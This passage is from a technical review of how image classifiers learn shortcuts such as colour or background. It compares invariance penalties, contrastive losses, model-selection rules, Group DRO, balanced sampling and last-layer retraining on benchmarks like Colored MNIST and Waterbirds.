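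The experiment does not show how much of the 14.5 points comes from the contrastive loss, because it has no run with separate training and no contrastive loss. Such a run might do badly, since the encoder would learn about the classes only through the penalty on class averages. A more useful control would train an encoder with cross-entropy, freeze it, and fit a new classifier on top. If this control also reached about 82%, the benefit would come from training the encoder and classifier separately, but if it stayed near 65%, the contrastive loss would be the more likely cause.

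The reconstruction losses also need a control. Zhu and colleagues describe the first row of the table both as their model without the contrastive loss and as training with cross-entropy only, so it is unclear whether that row keeps the reconstruction losses. No row uses the contrastive loss without the autoencoder. These results therefore don't show whether the three-part embedding is worth building, or whether a contrastive encoder with a separately trained classifier would perform as well.

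A more recent paper suggests why a contrastive loss may do little alongside cross-entropy. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) added a supervised contrastive stage after ordinary supervised training. Over three seeds, the area under the precision–recall curve changed by 0.0002, with a spread of 0.0096. The contrastive loss was between 4.40 and 4.62 when the stage began, compared with 5.34 for an embedding without any class structure and a minimum possible value of 4.28. Supervised training had therefore already achieved most of the possible reduction in the contrastive loss. In the scheme of Zhu and colleagues, cross-entropy does not train the encoder first, so the contrastive loss has more room to improve the embedding. This explanation fits both results, but neither study tested it.

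### Aligning three to seventeen environments

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an invariance penalty does harm when it has to align many different environments. The experiments change how varied the training data is, which Zhu and colleagues kept fixed.

Rotated-Colored MNIST has the same two classes and 25% label noise as Colored MNIST. Its environments form a grid that combines rotation angles, in steps of 45 degrees, with probabilities that the colour disagrees with the label, from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The test environment always has upright digits and a disagreement probability of 0.5, so colour gives no information about the label. On this test environment, a classifier that recognises shapes perfectly would average 75% accuracy, and one that uses only colour would average about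 50%.

The number of training environments rises from 3 to 17 while the total number of training pictures stays fixed, so each environment supplies about a sixth as many pictures with 17 as with 3. Fixing the total keeps the effect of a larger training set from being mistaken for a benefit of more varied environments. Nguyen and colleagues chose the final models using validation data from the training environments and used the test environment only for the final evaluation.

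The paper compares CORAL, which aligns the covariances of all environments, with its own method, MESSI, which aligns them in subsets. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The number after CORAL is the weight of its penalty.

| Training environments | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, 1 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 69.4 |
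| CORAL, 100 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 68.9 | 70.1 | 69.1 | 68.6 | 66.4 | 66.5 |
| CORAL, 500 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 60.0 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 66.2 | 62.8 | 59.8 |
| MESSI | 50.8 | 57.1 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 74.1 | 75.0 | 73.5 |

Strong CORAL's accuracy fell by 7.9 points from its peak, from 67.7% to 59.8%. Weak CORAL fell by 2.6 points, from 72.0% to 69.4%, and MESSI by 1.9 points, from 75.3% to 73.5%. CORAL with weights of 10 and 250 fell by 2.9 and 5.1 points, so the fall grew steadily with the strength of the penalty. This is the experiment's best evidence that the penalty itself lowers accuracy when there are many environments.

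The smaller falls are harder to interpret. The experiment has no ERM curve, so some or all of weak CORAL's decline could come from having fewer pictures per environment. The results also have no spreads, and the highest of eight noisy scores tends to be too high, which exaggerates any fall from the peak. MESSI differs from CORAL in architecture as well as in what it aligns. Nguyen and colleagues ran controls with a shared architecture, but on collections that include photographs, cartoons and sketches instead of these digits.

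With three training environments, MESSI and four of the five CORAL settings all scored exactly 50.79%. This would happen if every network ignored shape and followed the same rule, such as answering by colour alone. But according to the protocol, the experimenters drew the training environments at random from the grid, so colour would be a better cue than shape in only about 15% of draws of three environments. The identical scores near 50% are therefore surprising.

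The pattern would make sense if the environments had been added in grid order. The first five would then have disagreement probabilities from 0 to 0.4, so colour would agree with the label 80% of the time, compared with 75% for shape. With seven environments, where accuracy jumps, colour would agree only 67% of the time, making shape the better cue. The first nine training environments would contain only upright digits, and rotated digits would first appear in the tenth. Accuracy peaks at nine environments for MESSI and for every CORAL setting except the strongest. This order is inferred from the scores and contradicts the stated protocol. If it is right, the decline after nine environments comes from adding rotated digits to an upright training set, rather than from having more environments.

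Nguyen and colleagues report average accuracy in one test environment, but not worst-group accuracy. Matching and conflicting colours are equally common there, so weak CORAL's final 69.4% could mean 69.4% accuracy on both groups, or 90% on digits with matching colours and 48.8% on those with conflicting colours. A decline in the average could therefore mean that the classifier recognises shapes less well or that it relies more on colour.

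The decline also does not appear in every study. *ATLAS* (2026), which trains recommender systems for invariance across data sources, reports that results in new domains kept improving as the number of sources grew.

### The theorem on shrinking information

Nguyen and colleagues explain the decline with a theorem. Let Z be the embedding, Y the label and D the environment, and write I for mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a set of training environments, they consider the encoder that maximises

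I(Z; Y) − λ Σ_{i<j} I(Z; D | Y, D ∈ {i, j})

The first term rewards information about the label. For every pair of environments, the sum penalises any information in the embedding about which of the two a picture came from, given its label. Adding an environment adds pairs, and no pair's penalty can be negative, so the best achievable value of the objective cannot increase. If the best encoder always reduces the penalties to exactly zero, that value equals I(Z; Y), so the information about the label cannot increase either.

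The proof holds I(Z; Y) fixed as environments are added, even though the data used to calculate it change. This does not matter if the classes are equally common in every environment, as they nearly are here.

A larger problem is that the lost information may be the shortcut. Suppose two training environments use different angles, and colour disagrees with the label 10% of the time in both. An embedding that holds shape and colour meets the condition and carries 0.60 bits about the label. Now add an environment in which colour is random. The condition rules out colour, leaving at most the 0.19 bits that shape provides. The classifier becomes more reliable even though the embedding loses two thirds of its information about the label, as the theorem allows.

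After that, adding environments need not remove any more information. An encoder that recognises digits at every angle and ignores colour meets the condition in every cell of the grid and always keeps the same 0.19 bits. The theorem therefore does not predict that accuracy must fall on this dataset, and any decline must come from the difficulty of finding such an encoder with limited data and an imperfect penalty. CORAL also enforces a different condition, since it compares covariances without regard to the label.

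Invariance can discard useful information when environments have different useful features. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with two inputs, each +1 or −1. In two environments the first input equals the label and the second is noise, and in two more the roles are reversed. They argue that an embedding that is invariant across all four must suppress at least one of the useful inputs. This claim is too strong if the noise is equally likely to be +1 or −1, because the sum of the inputs then has the same distribution given the label in all four environments and allows 75% accuracy. Global invariance still lowers accuracy here, since a classifier that uses the informative input in each environment gets 100%. But a classifier can do this only if something else in the image reveals the environment.

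MESSI tries to learn which environments belong together. It has six small networks, called *experts*, on top of a shared encoder. A *router* gives each picture a set of weights over the experts, and the classifier uses the weighted sum of their outputs. For expert m, class c and environments i and j, the alignment penalty has the weight

a = σ(αρ_i) σ(αρ_j)

where ρ_i is the average weight that the router gives expert m on pictures of class c from environment i, σ is the logistic function, and α is 4. The penalty itself is an optimal-transport distance, based on the least total squared movement that would turn one set of embeddings into the other. Further terms encourage the router to choose clearly, to use all the experts, and to keep their outputs different.

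Despite the name "subset", MESSI aligns every pair of environments to some extent. The weight is 0.96 when an expert handles all the pictures of a class in both environments, and still 0.25 when it handles none of them, because σ(0) is 0.5. MESSI therefore aligns the pairs an expert handles up to four times as strongly as those it doesn't.

### What it takes to separate the effects

Kaur and colleagues came closest to separating the two shifts, because they tested colour alone, rotation alone and both. They trained at rotations of 15 and 60 degrees and tested at 90. They kept the label noise and the links between colour and label from the original Colored MNIST. Their method, CACM (causally adaptive constraint minimisation), applies a different penalty to each nuisance. It compares embeddings within each class and environment for colour, and compares whole environments for rotation. The table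 gives average test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Colour | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 61.9 | 25.2 |
| IRM | 50.0 | 61.2 | 39.6 |
| MMD | 29.7 | 62.2 | 24.1 |
| CACM | 70.4 | 62.4 | 54.1 |

CACM scored 4.6 points below the 75% ceiling with the colour shift alone and 12.6 points below it with the rotation shift alone. If these losses added up, it would score 57.8% with both shifts, but it scored 54.1%, which may indicate a small interaction. However, the ceiling stands in for a measured result with neither shift, and each column comes from separately trained networks. CACM also used colour labels, which the other methods did not, and all methods used validation data from the test distribution.

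Their photographs of toys gave a similar pattern, with lighting linked to category as before and viewing direction as the second nuisance. CACM scored 85.4% when only lighting shifted, 80.5% when only direction shifted and 69.6% when both did. Swapping the two penalties, so that each applied to the wrong nuisance, lowered accuracy under both shifts to 65.1%. Worst-group results come from a version of Waterbirds with added weather effects. Adding rain to the test pictures, which never occurred in training, lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 37.0% for ERM and from 84.5% to 70.5% for CACM. So a method that handles the background well can still lose much of its worst-group accuracy when a second nuisance shifts.

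*Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) used four versions of MNIST, all of which rotate the digits. Two add features whose link to the label reverses in the test environment, and two change the mix of digits. Aligning the training and test distributions handled rotation when it was the only shift, but when the reversing features were present, the aligned network could learn them. Because every version includes rotation, the experiments cannot measure the effect of the reversing features on their own.

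The next table compares the three designs that shift both colour and angle.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Kaur and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour in the test | New backgrounds | Link to label reversed | No link to label |
| Training angles | 0°, ±22.5°, ±45° | 15°, 60° | Multiples of 45° |
| Test angles | ±65°, ±75° | 90° | 0° |
| Colour tested alone | Yes | Yes | No |
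| Rotation tested alone | No | Yes | No |
| Worst group on digits | Yes, groups undefined | No | No |

A design that separates rotation, colour and their combination would test the same trained network under every condition.

1. Train on several angles, and use both colour strengths (90% and 80% agreement) at each one. In the data of Kaur and colleagues, each angle had its own colour strength, so a network could not vary one without the other.
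2. Render every test digit four times: at a familiar and at a steep angle, and in each case in the colour that matches its label and in the one that conflicts with it.
3. Report accuracy for each combination of label, colour and angle, with the minimum over all of them as the worst-group accuracy.
4. Subtract accuracy on conflicting colours from accuracy on matching colours, separately for the familiar and the steep angle.

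The difference in step 4 measures how much the network relies on colour. Suppose accuracy is 90% on matching and 60% on conflicting digits at a familiar angle, and 80% and 25% at a steep one. Rotation lowers accuracy on both kinds of digit, but the gap between them grows from 30 to 55 points, so the network relies more on colour when the digit is hard to read. With 500 digits in each of the four conditions, the standard error of the change in the gap is about 4 points, and usually less because the same digits appear in all four. Adding a condition with a new colour would cover the shift that Zhu and colleagues tested.

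To measure how much accuracy is lost by aligning many environments, the experiment needs three series with the same total number of pictures. One adds angles while the colour strengths stay fixed, one adds colour strengths at a fixed angle, and one adds both. Each series should include ERM, global alignment and alignment within subsets, using the same network. If accuracy under global alignment falls only in the series that add angles, and accuracy under ERM does not fall, then the loss comes from aligning rotated digits, not from the number of environments.

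## Choosing the penalty strength and the final model

A developer who trains with an invariance penalty has to choose its strength, along with other settings such as the learning rate and when to stop training. Developers usually train a model with each combination of settings and keep the one with the highest accuracy on a *validation set*, which is labelled data kept out of training. If the validation pictures come from the same environments as the training pictures, the shortcut works on them too, so this procedure favours models that use it.

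On the original Colored MNIST, a classifier that relies on colour scores 85% on validation digits from the two training environments, while one that ignores colour scores at most 75% on average. A penalty that makes the classifier ignore colour therefore lowers validation accuracy by about ten points, so choosing the penalty strength by validation accuracy leads to a value near zero. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) cites this as a major reason why models with high validation accuracy can do badly on the test data.

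Validation accuracy can also hide the failure completely. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, an ERM model had 99.0% validation accuracy on a version of Camelyon17 in which the hospital matched the label for 98% of the pictures, but its worst-group test accuracy was 9.2%. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and Lin, 2022) reports several real datasets on which accuracy on new data fell as accuracy on familiar data rose. On those datasets, selecting models by their accuracy on familiar data will miss the ones that do best on new data.

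### SCIL with and without its penalty

A lot can depend on this choice, as it does for SCIL, which adds an environment term with weight α to the supervised contrastive loss. The table gives test accuracy, with the standard deviation over ten seeds, from the November 2026 revision of *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations*.

| Method | How the experimenters chose the settings | Coloured digits (%) | Camelyon17 (%) |
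|---|---|---|---|
| SCIL, α = 0 | Validation data from the training environments | 25.5 ± 3.0 | 61.9 ± 3.8 |
| SCIL, α = 192 | After looking at the test results | 82.9 ± 12.1 | 72.7 ± 3.0 |
| ERM | Validation data from the training environments | 37.8 ± 2.6 | 65.8 ± 4.9 |
| Group DRO | Validation data from the training environments | 35.0 ± 2.9 | 68.4 ± 7.3 |

Ordinary validation chose α = 0, which switches the environment term off. Under that rule, SCIL scored 12.3 points below ERM on the digits and 3.9 points below it on Camelyon17. The penalty produced gains at α = 192, but that value was chosen with the help of test labels. The comparison with other methods on Camelyon17 is also uncertain because most of their results come from a public leaderboard, and the SCIL paper does not establish that their networks, preprocessing, training budgets and validation procedures match its own.

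The average gain is clear, because the standard error of the mean is only 3.8 points. Individual runs vary more, with a standard deviation of 12.1 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about one run in six falls below 71%, which matters to anyone who deploys a single model.

These figures are ordinary accuracy, and the experiments do not report worst-group accuracy. The test digits are white, so a high score does not show that the classifier would ignore the training colours if they appeared with the wrong digits.

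Stronger penalties did not help on PACS, which combines photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, or on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections. On both, ERM models with higher accuracy in the training environments also had higher accuracy in the new environment, so there was no conflict for the penalty to resolve. The SCIL paper cites a survey of 172 datasets in which the two accuracies often rose together. Before adding a penalty, a developer can check for a conflict by training ERM with many settings and plotting accuracy in a held-out environment against ordinary validation accuracy. If the two rise together, ordinary validation is probably adequate for that kind of shift.

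### The options and their costs

| Basis for the choice | What it costs | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Validation data from the training environments | Nothing extra | The shortcut also works in the validation data |
| One training environment held out at a time | One training run per environment for each setting | The training environments share the shortcut |
| A validation set with group labels | Labelling the nuisance, and finding enough rare examples | The smallest group has few pictures |
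| Worst-class accuracy | Nothing extra | The shortcut helps all classes equally |
| A strength fixed in advance | A reason for the value | The value comes from a dataset with a different loss or shift |

A fixed penalty strength is hard to carry over between datasets. The SCIL experiments used α = 1 for cell images and α = 192 for digits. A developer can instead set a target in advance, such as the smallest α at which a probe can hardly predict the nuisance within each class, with a limit on how much validation accuracy may drop. The SCIL paper mentions setting a target in advance as a possible approach but does not test it.

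### What DomainBed found

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They compared three such rules. Validating on the training environments assumes that the test data are similar to them. Holding out each training environment in turn assumes that the test environment is drawn from the same population of environments. They call validating on the test environment an oracle, because it requires data that the developer is not supposed to have. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

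| Basis for the choice | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, seven datasets | IRM, seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| One environment held out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM was level with ERM when models were selected using the training environments and 11.7 points ahead when they were selected using the test environment. Comparing IRM's 70.2% under test-environment selection with ERM's 52.0% under training-environment selection gives a gap of 18.2 points, but 6.5 of those come from giving only IRM access to the test environment. Most of ERM's gain from test-environment selection came from two datasets, Colored MNIST and the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita. The selection rule made much less difference on the other five.

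Holding out an environment did worst, mainly because of Colored MNIST. One possible explanation is that two of its three tests use training environments with opposite links between colour and label. A network that learns colour in one of them scores between 10% and 20% in the other, so a setting that barely trains the network looks better, because guessing scores 50%. In the third test, colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in the training environments, so following colour still scores higher than following shape in whichever one is held out. In all three tests, holding out one of the two training environments also leaves only one to train on, so a penalty that compares environments has nothing to compare.

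Selection on the test environment was still common in 2025. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) uses it throughout, and *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) uses it for Colored MNIST. *Moment Alignment* (2025) defends the practice by arguing that people are unlikely to deploy a model without first checking it on some data from where it will be used. This describes much real work, but a developer with labelled pictures from the new environment can also train on them, so a fair comparison would allow ERM to train on them too. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited oracle selection to 20 evaluations on the test environment, one per setting, and did not use that environment to decide when to stop training.

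One substitute for tuning on test data is to validate on an environment in neither the training nor the test data, such as the fourth hospital in Camelyon17. Another is to validate on training images altered to imitate a shift. The main results in *PEER pressure* (2025) rely on settings tuned on test data, but the paper also reports results with a validation set of altered training images, and its method still beat the baselines.

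### Holding out environments in 2026

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested whether a better rule for using held-out environments could beat ordinary validation. The study trained part of a pretrained network with 64 settings on each task. Zaveri used two datasets to develop this rule:

1. Keep the 16 settings with the highest ordinary validation accuracy.
2. For each of these, train with one training environment held out at a time, and measure accuracy on the held-out one.
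3. Choose the setting with the highest mean accuracy minus the standard deviation across held-out environments.

Zaveri then applied the rule, unchanged, to 14 test environments from two new datasets, Terra Incognita and SVIRO (pictures of car interiors). Averaged over the two datasets, the rule improved balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies in each class, by 0.1 points over ordinary validation, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0. Accuracy was higher in five environments and lower in nine. In all 14, the setting chosen by the rule had a better score on held-out training environments than the setting chosen by ordinary validation, so a better held-out score did not reliably mean better test accuracy.

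Individual results varied much more than the average, from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points in one car model. In 11 of the 14 environments, the winner changed from one training seed to another. The rule also takes more compute, since each shortlisted setting needs an extra training run for every training environment, or nine for each setting on SVIRO.

The study is inconclusive for shortcuts because it tuned ordinary training rather than an invariance penalty, and its environments differ mainly in how the pictures look. Ordinary validation worked well on the two development datasets, where the setting it chose was on average 0.9 points below the best of the 64. Held-out environments are more useful when the link between nuisance and label varies widely among the training environments. On coloured digits, for example, the link between colour and label would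 have to be weaker than 75% in at least one training environment, so that shape predicts the label better than colour does there.

### Selection with and without group labels

In *Change is Hard* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They tried 16 random settings per method, chose the best on validation data and trained it again with three seeds. They also tested rules for deciding when to stop training if no attributes are known. For each rule, the table shows how many percentage points worst-group accuracy was below the highest value reached during training.

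| Stopping rule | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

*Worst-class accuracy* is the lowest accuracy on any class, so computing it requires only class labels. Yang and colleagues call selecting models by it surprisingly effective, but its advantage seems to come mostly from class imbalance. On the four datasets they list as class-imbalanced, it beat selecting by overall accuracy by 10 to 31 points. The gain was 4.2 points on one of the other two datasets and 0.4 on MetaShift, where the only shift they list is a spurious correlation. In CelebA, blond people are rare, so selecting for accuracy on blond people also helps accuracy on blond men.

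Worst-class accuracy doesn't reveal a shortcut that works equally well for every class. On validation digits from the training environments of Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour is right 85% of the time in both classes, while one that uses only shape is right 75% of the time. Choosing a model by worst-class accuracy therefore favours colour, just as choosing by overall accuracy does.

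Some methods depend heavily on group labels for validation. Without any attribute labels, JTT's worst-group accuracy in this benchmark was 71.2% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA, compared with 69.1% and 57.6% for ERM. Park and colleagues say they chose the final version of every method by worst-group accuracy, including methods that train without group labels.

Good results without group labels for validation can also depend on how the validation set was built. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports strong worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the model is chosen by ordinary validation accuracy, but notes that the fairly balanced groups in that validation set probably helped. In a random sample of the training data, only 5% of the images would show a bird on a mismatched background.

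Group-labelled validation pictures can also be used to refit the network's last layer. On Waterbirds, Wang and colleagues found a large advantage over refitting on training pictures. The advantage shrank to 1.8 points on CelebA, where the smallest training group is much larger. Pictures used for refitting should not also be used to choose the best model, because the refitted layer has already adapted to them.

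### Selection noise

When the best of many models is chosen by its accuracy on a small group, that measured accuracy usually overstates the model's true accuracy. Each measurement is the true accuracy plus some luck, and the highest measurement usually includes good luck. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, describe this *winner's curse* and propose a correction for the confidence interval.

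Suppose a developer tries 20 penalty strengths, and every model has a true accuracy of 80% on the worst group. If the validation set has 50 pictures from that group, each model's measured accuracy has a standard error of 5.7 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores is 89.9% on average, almost ten points too high. The table gives this expected highest score for other cases.

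| Models compared | 50 pictures in the group (%) | 500 pictures in the group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.4 | 82.1 |
| 20 | 89.9 | 83.3 |
| 100 | 92.8 | 84.4 |

In practice the excess is smaller, because models tested on the same pictures tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess shrinks by about 30%. But checking every model after each pass through the training data adds many more candidates, which increases the excess.

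The noise also leads to wrong choices. If one of the 20 strengths gives a true accuracy of 85% and the others 80%, choosing the strength with the highest measured accuracy on a validation group of 50 pictures yields the best one only about one time in five, compared with about four times in five for 500 pictures. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, likewise finds that the bias is largest when samples are small, measurements are noisy and candidates are nearly equal.

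Results can be erratic when there are very few validation pictures, as in the reproducibility study, which had two per minority group. On one set of faces, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with correct group labels and 40.8% with inferred ones, even though most of the pictures inferred to be in one minority group did not belong there. The study suggests that unreliable selection is the most likely reason inferred labels sometimes do better than correct ones.

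When the worst group is very small, selecting on a score that covers more examples may work better. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) compared tuning on total loss with tuning on the worst group's loss. Tuning on the worst group's loss improved that group's result with 26,000 training examples, but with 260 it sometimes gave a worse result than tuning on total loss. Mussard and colleagues found that, with at least four classes and four styles, selecting on the mean of the three worst groups gave higher worst-group test accuracy than selecting on the worst group alone. Both alternatives reduce noise, but selecting on total loss again favours models that use the shortcut if the validation data contain it.

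SCIL's 57-point gain on the digits is far too large for selection noise to explain, but selection noise may fully explain a gain of one or two points on a small group.

### A protocol that a reviewer can check

1. **Split the data before training.** Keep all pictures of one object, patient or handwritten digit in the same part. List the number of pictures from each group in the training, validation and test sets. If the rare groups are small, move more of their pictures into validation and test, and use separate pictures for refitting the last layer.
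2. **Write down the selection rule.** State the score, the environments or groups it uses and how to break ties. If the rule is new, develop it on other datasets and freeze it before using this one, as Zaveri did.
3. **Give every method the same search budget.** DomainBed used 20 random settings per method, while *Moment Alignment* cut this to five to save time. Include a penalty of zero among the candidates, and tune ERM as thoroughly as the new method.
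4. **Fix the stopping rule.** Either train every model for the same number of steps or choose the stopping point with the validation score from step 2. Count each saved version of a model as another candidate.
5. **Average over seeds before choosing.** *Rank2Replace* (2026) trains all candidates with a common set of seeds, chooses the setting with the highest mean validation score and never uses test results for selection. Three seeds per setting are a reasonable minimum.
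6. **Train the chosen setting again with at least five new seeds, and test it once.** Report accuracy and counts for every group, and worst-group accuracy with its interval and its spread over seeds. Don't report the winning validation score as an estimate of accuracy. To include luck in the search itself, repeat the whole procedure with new splits and settings, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did three times.
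7. **Disclose every use of test data and group labels.** Plot validation and test accuracy against penalty strength, and mark the strength that the rule chose. If anyone looked at test results before choosing, label the result as oracle selection and compare it only with baselines tuned in the same way.

A program can render the validation digits in conflicting colours or at new angles, which provides hundreds of examples per group. The validation angles should differ from the test angles. For example, training could use rotations of up to 45 degrees, validation 60 degrees and the test 75 degrees. Otherwise, the final model is chosen using the same shift that the test is supposed to measure.

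## Comparing the result with simpler remedies

Papers on contrastive losses and invariance penalties often report large gains over ERM. But the new method usually also uses group labels, balanced batches or extra tuning, and any of these could explain the gain. To find out whether the loss itself helps, a developer has to compare it with simpler methods that use the same encoder, labels and amount of tuning.

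### Well-tuned ERM and equal sampling of groups

ERM can do much better than its published scores. In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) reran common methods on Waterbirds with a pretrained network. Earlier work had reported a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% for ERM, but their runs ranged from 65.7% to 80.1%, depending on data augmentation and early stopping. A fair ERM baseline therefore needs the same augmentation and stopping rule as the new method.

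Equal sampling of groups changes only which pictures enter each batch:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal probability for each group.
2. Pick a picture at random from that group.
3. Repeat until the batch is full, then train with ordinary cross-entropy.

Reweighting has the same effect on average as equal sampling. It keeps ordinary batches and multiplies each picture's loss by n/(G n_g), where n is the number of training pictures, G the number of groups and n_g the size of the picture's group. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of 21.4 and a landbird on land a weight of 0.34. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues argued for methods of this kind in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2022). Joshi and colleagues reached 88.1% with equal sampling.

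Balanced batches may account for much of the improvement that papers credit to a penalty. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, trained a second classifier to predict the nuisance and penalised overlap between the image regions that the two classifiers rely on. They gave every method a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network) and 20 trial settings, but ERM used random batches, while the other methods balanced theirs by group or environment. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 23.7%, and the 11 other methods and variants all scored between 84.4% and 87.5%.

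Their preliminary tests better separate the effect of the penalty from that of equal sampling. With the same cosine penalty, worst-group validation accuracy was 18.1% with random sampling and 85.7% with equal sampling of groups. Across 11 versions of the penalty, it was at most 53.4% with random sampling and at least 79.7% with equal sampling. The comparison lacks an ERM run with equal sampling, so it doesn't show how much the penalty adds.

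### Group DRO

Group DRO minimises the loss of the group that currently does worst:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the network's weights and L_g is the average loss in group g. As Jo and colleagues explain, this is equivalent to letting an opponent choose non-negative group weights q_g that sum to 1, so as to make Σ_g q_g L_g as large as possible. Training alternates between the two sides:

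1. Start with equal weights, q_g = 1/G.
2. Compute each group's average loss on the current batch.
3. Replace each q_g with q_g exp(η L_g), then divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Update the network by one gradient step on Σ_g q_g L_g.

η controls how fast the group weights change. If η = 0.01 and one group's loss stays 1.0 higher than another's, the ratio of their weights grows by about 1% per step, or tenfold in about 230 steps.

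Group DRO needs strong regularisation because a large network can memorise its training pictures. Once the training loss is near zero in every group, there is no worst group left to improve, and the network can do as badly on new pictures as one trained with ERM. A strong penalty on large weights, or early stopping, prevents this. Sagawa and colleagues used a strong weight penalty to get their large gain over ERM on CelebA.

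A comparison by Park and colleagues shows how much the set-up matters. In their main table, they quote 78.6% for Group DRO on Waterbirds, 12.6 points below their own method, SCER. When they compared SCER with an early-stopping version of Group DRO, under that version's published set-up, SCER scored 91.7% and Group DRO 90.7%, a lead of only one point.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed deep feature reweighting in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). Joshi and colleagues describe the procedure:

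1. Train a network with ERM and freeze everything except the last layer.
2. Draw a random subset of the group-labelled validation data, with equal numbers from each group.
3. Fit a new linear layer to the frozen embeddings, with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights.
4. Repeat with other random subsets and average the resulting layers.

This simpler method reached 90.6% on Waterbirds in the paper's runs. It trains on validation pictures and needs examples of the rare groups. A fair comparison therefore lets the contrastive method refit its last layer on the same pictures.

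The next table lists worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds from four papers. Park and colleagues quote theirs from the benchmark of Yang and colleagues. The figures in *SAGE* (2026) match those that the methods' inventors or early users published.

| Method | Joshi and colleagues (%) | Medina and colleagues (%) | Park and colleagues (%) | *SAGE* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.7 to 80.1 | 23.7 | 69.1 | – |
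| Equal sampling | 88.1 | – | 77.7 | – |
| Group DRO | 85.7 | 86.0 | 78.6 | 89.9 |
| Last layer retrained | 90.6 | – | 91.0 | 92.9 |
| Correct-N-Contrast | – | – | – | 88.5 |

Correct-N-Contrast scores ten points higher than Group DRO or one point lower, depending on which paper the Group DRO figure comes from. Its own score is also uncertain. Joshi and colleagues included the method in their software, but their results differed substantially from the published numbers, and they could not resolve the discrepancy.

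Copying baseline results from earlier papers remains common. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) trains a vision transformer by prompt tuning, but takes its baseline results from the original papers where available. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) gives baselines the same tuning budget as its own method only on datasets that lack published results.

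### A stronger pretrained encoder

Replacing the encoder is another remedy and requires no new loss. In June 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tabulated results on four photographic and mixed-style image collections. OfficeHome and DomainNet, like PACS, combine photographs with drawings and other styles. DeiT-S/16 is a small vision transformer, a newer type of network than ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

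| Training method | Encoder | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | ResNet-50 | 83.8 | 66.6 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 59.8 |
| CORAL | ResNet-50 | 83.5 | 66.0 | 43.8 | 39.2 | 58.1 |
| IRM | ResNet-50 | 81.1 | 58.2 | 38.7 | 30.6 | 52.2 |
| Adversary (DANN) | ResNet-50 | 79.4 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 31.6 | 52.2 |
| ERM | DeiT-S/16 | 86.2 | 72.2 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 61.9 |

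With the ResNet-50, none of these three penalties matched ERM on any collection. Changing the encoder raised ERM's average by 2.1 points but lowered its accuracy on the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita by 5.2. IRM's deficit also depends on the set-up. It is 7.6 points here but was only 1.0 point on the seven collections of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, which include these four.

These averages do not show which method performs best on the worst group. Each figure is a mean over test environments, with no breakdown by label and nuisance value, so a method could improve on a rare group and still have a lower average. These datasets also contain few shortcuts for a penalty to remove, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz pointed out.

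### Worst-group accuracy of image-text models

Large encoders trained on pictures and captions still do badly on some groups. The next table shows results for encoders that classify images using only text descriptions of the classes, without any training on the dataset. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested base-sized versions of CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2. *SegDebias* (2025) and *PRISM* (2025) report results for a larger CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14.

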